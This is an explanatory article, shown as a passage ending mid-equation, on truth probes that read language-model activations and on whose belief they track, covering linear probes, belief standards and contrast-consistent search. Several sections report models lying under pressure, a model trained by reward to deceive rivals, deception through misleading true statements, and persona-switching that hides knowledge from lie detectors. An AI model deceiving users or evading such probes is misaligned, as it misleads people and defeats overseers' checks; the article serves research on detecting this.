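# Whose beliefs do truth probes read? The model's own, a human's or a character's

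## Truth probes and the beliefs they might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes in a language model's internal activity while the model processes a statement and scores whether the statement is true. Researchers build such probes because a model's answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it. But a model may hold several kinds of information that look like truth: what it treats as true itself, what most people would say, what the person it is talking to thinks, and what is true according to a character it is playing. These all agree on ordinary questions, so a probe can sort ordinary statements almost perfectly without showing which of them it is reading.

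### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, mostly words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute probabilities for the next token. For example, given "Mike Trout plays for the", a model might predict "Angels" (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*).

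The numbers a model computes as it processes text are its activations. Most probes read them from the residual stream, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as the central pathway that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Information flows only forward through the text, so in "The earth is round", only the vector over "round" can contain information about the whole sentence. Many probes therefore read the vector over a statement's last token.

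A vector of 8,192 numbers, the size in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. To find how far the point lies along some direction in that space, one multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a weighted sum of this sort rises and falls with some property of the text, the model represents that property linearly. A linear probe is just such a weighted sum. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2016, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In the most common version, logistic regression, a function σ then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

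p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs each one through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer, and adjusts w and b until p(x) is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Training the probe does not change the language model. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true statements and uses the difference as the direction.

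The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. Say three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with an AUROC near 0 ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, which it could hardly do without having picked up something closely related to truth.

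### Why people want truth probes

Models sometimes fail to produce answers that their activations contain. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is or which label a musician records for, and had each model answer every question 1,000 times. It then compared how well the model's output probabilities and a linear classifier on its activations ranked right answers above wrong ones. The classifier did better in all three models, by 40 percent on average, with gains from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries.

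Models also say things that conflict with what they otherwise treat as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are correct) from honesty (whether its statements match those beliefs). In its tests, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

A lie, on a common definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a probe that reliably read belief could detect lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish two hopes for such detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it may be useful even if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a developer could state with, say, 95 percent confidence that a model does not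 believe it has a certain goal. The strong hope depends on whose belief the probe reads. *Did you lie?* found that the detectors available in June 2026 could not support such claims. Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more elaborate probes on far more data and caught lies about hidden goals much more reliably. Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception, because some models can deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, as Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

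### The candidates

A model may represent other people's beliefs because of how developers train it. They first train a base model to predict how documents continue, and documents are full of people who disagree. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what David knows and Linda does not. The paper uses the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate. In a second phase, post-training, the developer adjusts the model to answer as a helpful assistant, though it can still play other characters. On the paper's account, this assistant is itself a persona, refined and made the default.

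A truth probe might therefore have found any of several features. The *model's own belief* is what the model itself treats as true, whoever it is describing or imitating. Whether models have such beliefs is disputed, and experimenters often use a measurable stand-in, the *default belief*, which is what the model consistently says as its standard assistant character when it has no incentive to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) establishes it by asking each question five times under a plain assistant prompt.

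*Predicted human belief* is the model's estimate of what a person would think is true, whether that person is a typical human, an evaluator or the user. An *attributed belief* is one that the model represents as held by someone it reads about or talks to but is not playing. The two overlap for the user, but an attributed belief belongs to a particular individual and may rest on something that individual has said. *Persona belief* is what is true according to the character the model is currently playing.

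All of these are *truth-like features*, meaning that they agree with truth on ordinary questions and are consistent under negation, since whoever accepts a statement rejects its denial. A cruder candidate is the likelihood of the text, which is the probability the model assigns to the sentence as a piece of writing. True sentences are often more likely than false ones, but adding a "not" need not make a likely sentence unlikely, or an unlikely one likely.

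### A table of verdicts

Suppose a well-informed model is playing an astronomer who follows Ptolemy in placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. The user is a meteorologist who has just accidentally written that 7 × 8 is 54. Likelihood here means how likely a statement is as ordinary modern text, outside the role-play. The verdicts under each candidate are as follows.

| Statement | Model's own belief | Predicted belief of a typical human | Belief attributed to the user | Persona belief (astronomer) | Likelihood of the text |
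|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy. (everyday fact) | True | True | True | True | High |
| Rome is in Egypt. (everyday falsehood) | False | False | False | False | Low |
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. (popular misconception) | False | True | False | No view | High |
| The Earth travels around the Sun once a year. (the astronomer rejects it) | True | True | True | False | High |
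| 7 × 8 = 54. (the user has endorsed it) | False | False | True | False | Low |
| A new compound dissolves in water. (the model has worked it out; no human knows) | True | No view | No view | No view | Middling |

Now train a probe on everyday statements alone, thousands of them, all like the first two rows. Logistic regression picks the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = −Σ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ]

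where xᵢ is the activation for statement i and yᵢ its label, 1 or 0. The candidates enter this formula only through the labels. Labels taken from the model's own beliefs are a string of ones and zeros, and labels taken from the astronomer's beliefs are the same string. So are the labels from the other three columns, if high likelihood counts as 1. There is one loss function and hence one probe, whatever name the researcher gives it. Testing it on fresh everyday statements does not help, because the labels agree there too. An AUROC of 0.99 is 0.99 for every column.

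Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement of candidate labels "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates its effect in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value and the answer the game prescribes therefore always match with allies and always differ with rivals. Jayabahu took a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to deceive every rival, and fitted a truth probe on ally conversations only. On rival conversations, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the true value and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two scores must sum to one because the labels are opposite. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 for the true value, so that value could still be decoded. This second probe had seen more examples, and it may have read a retained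 copy of the prompt, which stated the secret outright, but neither caveat affects the point about labels.

Training on ambiguous data does not always lead a probe to the wrong candidate, though. In one Mistral-7B model, the probe fitted only on allies scored 0.969 on rivals. With Llama-3.1-8B, two probes from different wordings of the system prompt were both flawless on held-out ally conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations. How a probe behaves beyond its training data therefore has to be measured for each probe.

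More data of the same kind cannot settle whether a probe reads truth or human opinion, and Levinstein and Herrmann explain why the right data is hard to get. An image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand may learn to tell grass from sand, which can be fixed by adding photographs of cows on sand. The equivalent for truth is a statement whose truth value differs from what people believe. But people must supply the labels, and they can do so with confidence mainly where opinion is settled. Levinstein and Herrmann list other features that would have passed on the datasets they examined, including "true and commonly believed", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "believed by person X". Obscure questions can help rule out some of these alternatives. Few people have any view on the record labels in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, so a feature for what a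 typical person believes should do badly there, though a feature for what reference works say would do well.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their probes track truth or what is "commonly believed", having trained them on simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the size of numbers. They also tested for a causal effect. Adding a probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements moved the model's true-or-false judgment 85 percent of the way to the one it gives for true statements. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction in judging statements, but it does not favour one column of the table over another, because a model could equally well judge simple statements by whether people commonly believe them.

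### Tests that separate the candidates

A row can distinguish two candidates only if their verdicts differ. The lightning proverb separates the model's own belief from a typical human's but not from the meteorologist's. The astronomer's verdict is the only one that differs from the rest on the Earth's orbit, as is the user's on the multiplication error. Typical human belief and likelihood have the same verdict in every row, so no result on these six statements could distinguish them.

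Negation can separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" as the most probable country, although the resulting sentence is false and hardly anyone believes it. Across whole datasets, Marks and Tegmark found that truth and likelihood correlate at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. Probes they trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. A probe that still ranks true statements above false ones on such data is therefore not reading likelihood alone.

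When two candidates give opposite verdicts on every item, an AUROC near 1 means the probe follows the first candidate, one near 0 means it follows the second, and one around 0.5 means it follows neither, or some blend. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected a false statement. Probes that had transferred well among several kinds of ordinary truth dropped to an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well, so the model did contain a direction that tracked truth in both settings, but training on the ordinary data alone had not found it.

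A probe can pass one such test and fail the next. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts and their negations, in chat format, and ran it on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUROC was 1.000 on questions where the context had made the false answer the more probable text. They then asked for sums such as 7 + 6, with the instruction to answer in square brackets, and offered the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The AUROC fell to 0.105. The table above has no column for whether an answer follows instructions, and nobody has a complete list of the columns it would need.

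An experimenter can also hold truth fixed and vary only who believes the statement. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compare false statements that Darwin would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves, with false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected. Since both groups are false, truth can't explain any difference in how far role-playing Darwin shifts their probe scores. The difference could reflect the persona's beliefs, but it could also arise because claims Darwin accepted are more likely to appear in text written in his voice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence.

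People most want truth probes for the cases in the last row of the table, which is the only row nobody can label. Experimenters have to work with the middle rows, where the truth is on record and somebody disagrees with it, and can only infer from those cases what holds in the last row.

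## What would count as the model's own belief

A feature can correlate with truth without being a belief. Beliefs also cohere with one another, and whoever has them acts on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) turns these ideas into four standards for a feature inside a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each standard is a matter of degree, and the better a feature meets them, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the possibility that no feature meets the standards well enough, in which case they see little point in attributing beliefs to language models.

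Researchers usually measure a person's beliefs from outside. For example, they can ask someone for the probability x of some event, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it does not. People maximise their expected winnings under this scheme by stating their real estimate. A language model can't collect the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and edit all of its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief there.

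### Four standards and a close rival

To see how much the standards exclude, take as a rival a feature that tracks what a good encyclopedia says.

*Accuracy* requires that a probe reading the feature get most answers right on questions the model ought to know. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, most of the relevant ones have to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Like training labels, the accuracy test is limited to settled questions, so it can't cover whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. The encyclopedia feature passes easily, since encyclopedias are reliable on settled questions.

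*Coherence* requires a probe's scores to be both consistent and rich. If they are consistent, the probe scores a statement and its negation oppositely, and scores "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If they are rich, a probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" also works on the two joined by "and". A researcher can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probe should score exactly one of the two as true.

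Coherence alone excludes very little. The claims that would be true in some other possible world are perfectly coherent, and Ptolemaic astronomy is reasonably coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein also count "believed by most Westerners" among the rivals that pass, though majority opinion can be incoherent. If Ann and Ben believe P while Ben and Cal believe Q, a majority of the three believes each claim, but only Ben believes both. The encyclopedia feature would fail on the number of stars if it marked only what the encyclopedia states outright, but it could pass if it graded how well a statement fits with everything in the encyclopedia.

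*Uniformity* requires the same feature, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A direction that pointed towards truth for cities and away from it for numbers would not meet this requirement, because it would have to be read in two different ways. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. A model with a separate mechanism for tracking truth in each subject would in some sense still have beliefs, but a probe trained on geography couldn't be used to find the model's beliefs about a job candidate. Better tools could make more models count as uniform. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complicated sentences work better at later layers, so a method that chose the layer to suit the sentence might work across many subjects where a probe at one fixed layer fails.

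The encyclopedia feature is uniform only across subjects an encyclopedia covers. It doesn't represent whether the user's code contains a bug or whether the user has mentioned owning a dog. Questions about such private facts can therefore rule out the encyclopedia feature, but they can't rule out a feature for what a well-informed reader of the conversation would conclude.

Much therefore depends on the fourth standard, *use*, which requires the model to draw on the feature, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces its output. Experimenters test for this by changing the feature and observing the effect. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If someone pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, its advice probably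 depended on the feature. This test is more demanding than Marks and Tegmark's, which shifted the model's true-or-false judgments, because a model could make those judgments perfectly well with an encyclopedia feature.

How a model uses a feature can show whether the feature is the model's own belief, but only in tasks where that belief and the alternatives lead to different actions. Suppose a model has good evidence that a bridge can carry 5 tonnes, while the encyclopedia gives the limit as 10. The model needs a feature for the encyclopedia's claim to quote it, but should rely on its own belief to route a 7-tonne lorry away from the bridge. Changing the belief feature should then send the lorry across the bridge without affecting the quotation, while changing the encyclopedia feature should alter only the quotation. Lying offers a similar contrast, because a model has to keep track of the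 truth to lie competently.

We need to know a model's goal before we can say what a given belief should make it do. Truthful and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, but they behave quite differently. The effect of a change is easier to predict in grammar. If an experimenter switches the feature for the number of the word "people" from plural to singular, the model's prediction for the next word should change from "are" to "is". Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledged in 2024 that no comprehensive test of this kind existed for belief.

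The standards also don't settle whose belief a feature represents. When a model plays the Ptolemaic astronomer, a feature for the astronomer's beliefs meets them too, because it is right about most everyday matters, is coherent, applies to every subject and influences everything the model says in the role. Researchers hold at least four views about whose belief it is, and these lead to different expectations of what a truth probe should find.

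### Knowledge in the network

On one view, knowledge belongs to the network, whichever character is speaking. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this possibility against critics who hold that a system trained to predict the next word cannot know anything. They argue that the critics confuse the goal of training with how the network achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some areas. Tracking the truth could also help a network predict text. People who disagree about the Moon landing agree about nearly everything else, so a model might store the facts once and add each writer's departures from them, which would take less storage than a full set of beliefs for every writer.

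Even researchers who prefer to speak of characters sometimes appeal to what the network knows. Marks and colleagues consider why an AI assistant might miscount the r's in "strawberry", and compare the mistake to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Marks and colleagues think the assistant probably miscounts because the underlying network does not know the number.

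If the network has knowledge of its own, a truth probe should find a feature that stays the same when the character changes. When the model plays an astronomer who denies that the Earth goes round the Sun, the feature should still mark the claim as true. Sturgeon and colleagues report something close to this for prompted role-play, which changed their models' output much more than their internal representation of truth. The feature should also cover facts that no character states, such as the answers that Gekhman and colleagues decoded from models that never produced them.

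### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that the network believes anything. They describe a language model as a simulator and the characters it generates as simulacra. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs insofar as the model convincingly plays a character who has them, but the simulator has no beliefs of its own, "not even simulated versions". For example, a model whose training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the reigning champions. This looks like an honest mistake, but on their account the model is playing a knowledgeable person speaking in 2018.

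Shanahan and colleagues' main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the range of possible objects. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. The model never commits to one role, and the conversation gradually narrows the range of roles that fit. They note that a chatbot could avoid this problem in the game by recording an object in a private monologue, which today's reasoning models can do.

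If they are right, a truth probe can at best read the beliefs of whichever character, or mixture of characters, the model is playing. Its output for a claim about the Earth's orbit should change when the model switches to playing the astronomer, and better training data would not make it read the model's own beliefs. The game also suggests that a probe should find no settled answer to whether the object is a banana until the chatbot has named an object.

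A stable truth feature would not strictly refute Shanahan and colleagues, however. They aim to provide a vocabulary for describing behaviour, so they take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. They could accept that the simulator relies on a feature that tracks truth and still deny that the feature is anyone's belief.

A stronger argument applies to base models, which have had no post-training. A base model learns to imitate the processes that produced its training text, and nearly all of these involve humans, from a lone author to the many contributors to a wiki page. Anything in the model that resembles a belief would then be part of a simulation of humans. The nearest thing to its own opinion would be an evidence-weighted consensus that it computes before adjusting for the particular writer. If this argument is right, a probe on a base model can find only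 predicted human belief, and a distinct belief of the model's own could emerge only after post-training has favoured one consistent character.

But a model often needs more than people's beliefs to predict text. If two hikers in a story expect to cross a bridge that a flood has carried away, the next paragraph depends on the bridge being gone. The story's author knew about the flood, so a model could still predict that paragraph from a human belief. Tide-gauge readings and the output of a computer program, however, depend on facts that nobody chose and perhaps nobody foresaw. Representing the facts themselves would help a model predict such text.

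### The default assistant

Marks and colleagues, who treat the default assistant as one of the personas that a network can simulate, regard it as questionable to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the persona, as one would to a character in a story. Their *persona selection model* describes how this persona, which they call the Assistant, comes about. The first phase of training leaves the network with a distribution over possible assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Post-training then works roughly like Bayesian updating. Each training example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and it shifts weight towards the assistants who would have answered x with y:

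P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) · P(persona)

The result is still a distribution, and each conversation shifts it further, so Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent person. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Their best guess is that the network was combining two incompatible versions of the Assistant, one who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions and one who is good at arithmetic. In such a case, a probe for the Assistant's belief might not find a single answer.

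Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network has aims of its own and hides them behind the Assistant. At the other, it has no aims and runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play, and they give an example in which this could deceive people even though no character lies. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network may learn to play an Alice who lies, or it may learn to switch to Bob, who truthfully says he doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A probe for the speaker's beliefs would flag Alice's denial but not Bob's, while a probe for what the network knows would flag both,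 provided that the network still represents the results while it plays Bob.

von Klinski and colleagues define lying relative to the assistant's default belief, which they establish by repeated sampling under a plain prompt. Any statement that contradicts it counts as a lie, even if it is what the current character believes. By this definition, a model playing a staunch conspiracy theorist lies when it denies the Moon landing, although the character is sincere. They chose the definition for reasons of safety, since users read the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

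On this view, a successful probe agrees with the default assistant no matter who is speaking. A probe for the network's knowledge usually does too. The two probes give different results when the network contains knowledge that the default assistant doesn't express. For example, a model that switches to Bob would deny all knowledge of the Olympics every time under the plain prompt, so anyone who sampled it repeatedly would conclude that it knew nothing about them. Von Klinski and colleagues' dataset can't settle such cases, because they discarded the questions that the assistant got wrong. On every remaining question, the default assistant's belief is true. This suits their purpose of testing whether probes recover knowledge that a model demonstrably has but contradicts in role-play.

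### Belief as whatever predicts well

Pragmatists care less about who the believer is than about whether an attribution of knowledge or belief works. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One of them, drawn from J. L. Austin, defines knowledge as belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions. On this account, a model believes p if it has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives. It believes p in a fuller sense if it also believes everything that follows from p and nothing that contradicts p. It knows p in the pragmatic sense if p is true, the model probably believes p in the fuller sense, and the same holds for the relevant claims that p leads to. For example, if someone edits a model so that it gives a new team for Lionel Messi, its answers about his league and country of residence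 should change as well.

On a broad reading of this definition, whatever in the weights makes the predictions succeed counts as knowledge, whether it is a single direction or many scattered mechanisms. A truth probe should then target whatever supports correct answers across a group of related questions. Even the encyclopedia feature would qualify if it did that. The definition is too narrow for lie detection, though, because it covers only true beliefs. Someone who sincerely says something false is not lying, so a lie detector has to recognise mistaken beliefs too. The choice of definition is also partly a matter of taste. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed about a hundred people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

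A related position, interpretationism, allows for mistaken beliefs. In Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) formulation, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests how good these predictions are, without addressing whether this is the right account of belief.

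They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding which patients to test for chronic kidney disease, working out whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they used 16 different prompts. Some asked for a probability and some for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out, while others offered bets or specified the costs of different mistakes. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that the probability Pⱼ of a "yes" obeys

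log [Pⱼ / (1 − Pⱼ)] = αⱼ + βⱼ · log [z / (1 − z)]

where α and β belong to the prompt and stay the same for every case, while z belongs to the case and stays the same for every prompt. Suppose a prompt offers a bet that is worth taking if the event has a probability above one third, and that α = log 4 and β = 2. At z = 1/3 the model accepts half the time, at z = 0.6 nine times in ten, and at z = 0.2 one time in five. The formula has to be this rigid for the test to mean anything, because with enough freedom a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

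Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer z for new cases, then used z to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of their variance. Predictions for less capable models were much worse. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate even for kinds of prompts and areas not used to fit the formula, and using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. For capable models and well-defined questions, these results make it hard to keep doubting, as Herrmann and Levinstein did, that stable beliefs can be found in language models from behaviour alone.

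They also suggest a new kind of label for truth probes. A researcher could train a probe to predict z instead of the truth, because z records which way a model leans even when the model is wrong. But a coherent z does not show whose belief it is, since a model that consistently answered as a typical doctor would, ignoring better information of its own, would also produce one.

Smolin and Wilder ask whether the beliefs they infer belong to the base model, to a persona or to a single run of the model. They let a model reason about a case for a while, split the run into independent branches, and compared the beliefs they elicited from each branch. Beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute them to a particular run rather than to the base model. A label taken from the model's final answers may therefore be wrong for activations recorded before the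 model started to reason.

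## How contrast-consistent search looks for truth without labels

Most truth probes need labels for which statements are true, but these may contain people's mistakes and don't exist for questions that nobody can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without these labels.

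Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its denial have opposite truth values. A researcher answers every question both ways, then searches the model's activations for a direction along which the two answers get opposite, confident scores. Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model other than truth to behave this way.

Unfortunately, all truth-like features do, including those for popular belief. Later researchers proved that even features unrelated to truth can satisfy the method's requirements.

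### From questions to pairs of activations

A researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one is true. The answers can also be "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "choice 1" and "choice 2" for two possible endings to a story. The researcher needs to know that the two answers can't both be right, but doesn't need to know which one is.

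The model then processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation over the last token of each, calling it a⁺ for the "Yes" version and a⁻ for the "No" version. The texts differ in their final word and in whether they are true. The difference in wording is a problem because a probe that detected only the word "Yes" would score every "Yes" version 1 and every "No" version 0. These scores would be perfectly consistent and confident, but you couldn't tell from them which version is true.

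To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues centre the two halves separately. They compute the average activation μ⁺ of all the "Yes" versions and the average μ⁻ of all the "No" versions, and subtract each from its own half:

ã⁺ᵢ = a⁺ᵢ − μ⁺ and ã⁻ᵢ = a⁻ᵢ − μ⁻

Suppose that along some direction "Yes" contributes 5 and "No" contributes −5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. For the questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", the "Yes" versions lie at 6 and 4, and the "No" versions at −6 and −4. Subtracting the "Yes" average of 5 from the "Yes" versions leaves 1 and −1, and subtracting the "No" average of −5 from the "No" versions leaves −1 and 1, so the true texts are now positive and the false ones negative.

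This works because the right answer is "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other. If it were "Yes" to both, the "Yes" versions would both lie at 6 and the "No" versions at −6, and centring would remove the information about truth along with that about the last word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to have equal numbers of each answer, which someone without labels could not do.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how much this matters by training CCS on proposed solutions to school maths problems. When all the training solutions were correct, the probe did much worse than one trained on a balanced set, as the arithmetic suggests. To their surprise, a probe trained only on incorrect solutions did at least as well as the balanced one, so real activations are evidently not just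 the sum of a word effect and a truth effect.

### The two losses

The probe has the same form as in logistic regression, applied to the centred activation:

p(a) = σ(w · ã + b)

Write p⁺ for its score on the "Yes" version of a question and p⁻ for its score on the "No" version. With no labels to fit, CCS chooses w and b to make two penalties small:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

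The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of the two scores is 0. CCS adds the two losses for each pair and minimises the average over all pairs.

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
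| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 are fairly confident and nearly consistent, because 0.9 is close to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A probe could reach zero loss by scoring everything 0.5 if there were no confidence loss, or by scoring everything 0 if there were no consistency loss.

Training starts from a random direction and adjusts it to reduce the total loss. Burns and colleagues do this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss. The starting point can greatly affect accuracy. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starts. All of them reached 99 percent accuracy on statements about cities, but on one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent.

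To answer a new question, CCS averages the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives ½ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

Averaging can produce the right answer even when the probe is inconsistent. If it scores "Yes" at 0.99 and "No" at 0.8, it rates both as likely to be true, but the average of 0.99 and 1 − 0.8 is about 0.6, which still favours "Yes". Fabien Roger re-ran the CCS experiments for *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) and found that this happens often on questions outside the training set. The loss there sometimes exceeded 0.20, the loss a probe would get by scoring everything 0.4. So a CCS probe may answer new questions accurately without having found a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

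### Which end means "true"

CCS sorts texts into two groups without indicating which group is the true one, because a probe that scores every true text 0.9 and every false text 0.1 has the same loss as one that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy on the test set with each group treated as the true one and reported the higher figure, so a probe with 30 percent accuracy counts as having 70 percent.

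This takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it means no probe can score below 50 percent and a random probe will usually score above it. Roger found that untrained probes pointing in random directions averaged 75 percent on some easy datasets. Burns replied that the trained probes were still far better, since raising accuracy from 75 to 95 percent cuts the errors to a fifth.

Choosing the sign by accuracy can also hide the difference between truth and popular belief. On a test set containing only popular misconceptions and their denials, a probe that read popular belief would get every item wrong. Reversing its sign would raise its accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, making it look like a perfect detector of truth. A fair test has to choose the sign using statements everyone agrees on, such as "Rome is in Italy", and keep that sign for statements where popular belief and truth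 differ.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels if the model can handle "and" and "or". If the probe puts statements x and y in different groups, one of them is true and the other false. Then "x and y" must be false and "x or y" must be true, so the group containing "x and y" is the false one. They did not use this method in their evaluations, and later studies, including those by Canavan and colleagues, still use labels to pick the sign. The method also would not show whose belief the probe reads. People who reject y also reject "x and y", so the same reasoning would find the sign of a probe that reads popular belief.

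### A simpler variant, and the role of salience

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither loss. For each question, they subtract one centred activation from the other:

dᵢ = ã⁺ᵢ − ã⁻ᵢ

Much of what the activations contain, such as the topic of the question, is the same in both halves and cancels out. In the example with the cats, the differences are 2 for the question whose answer is "Yes" and −2 for the one whose answer is "No". The method then takes the *top principal component* of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most:

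w* = the vector w of length 1 that maximises Var(w · dᵢ)

It puts questions with a positive w* · dᵢ in one group and those with a negative value in the other. As with CCS, someone still has to decide which group is which.

It may seem odd that the direction of greatest variation should have anything to do with consistency. A team at EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, explained the connection in 2024. Let A be the position of a "Yes" version along w, and B that of the matching "No" version. Then

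Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

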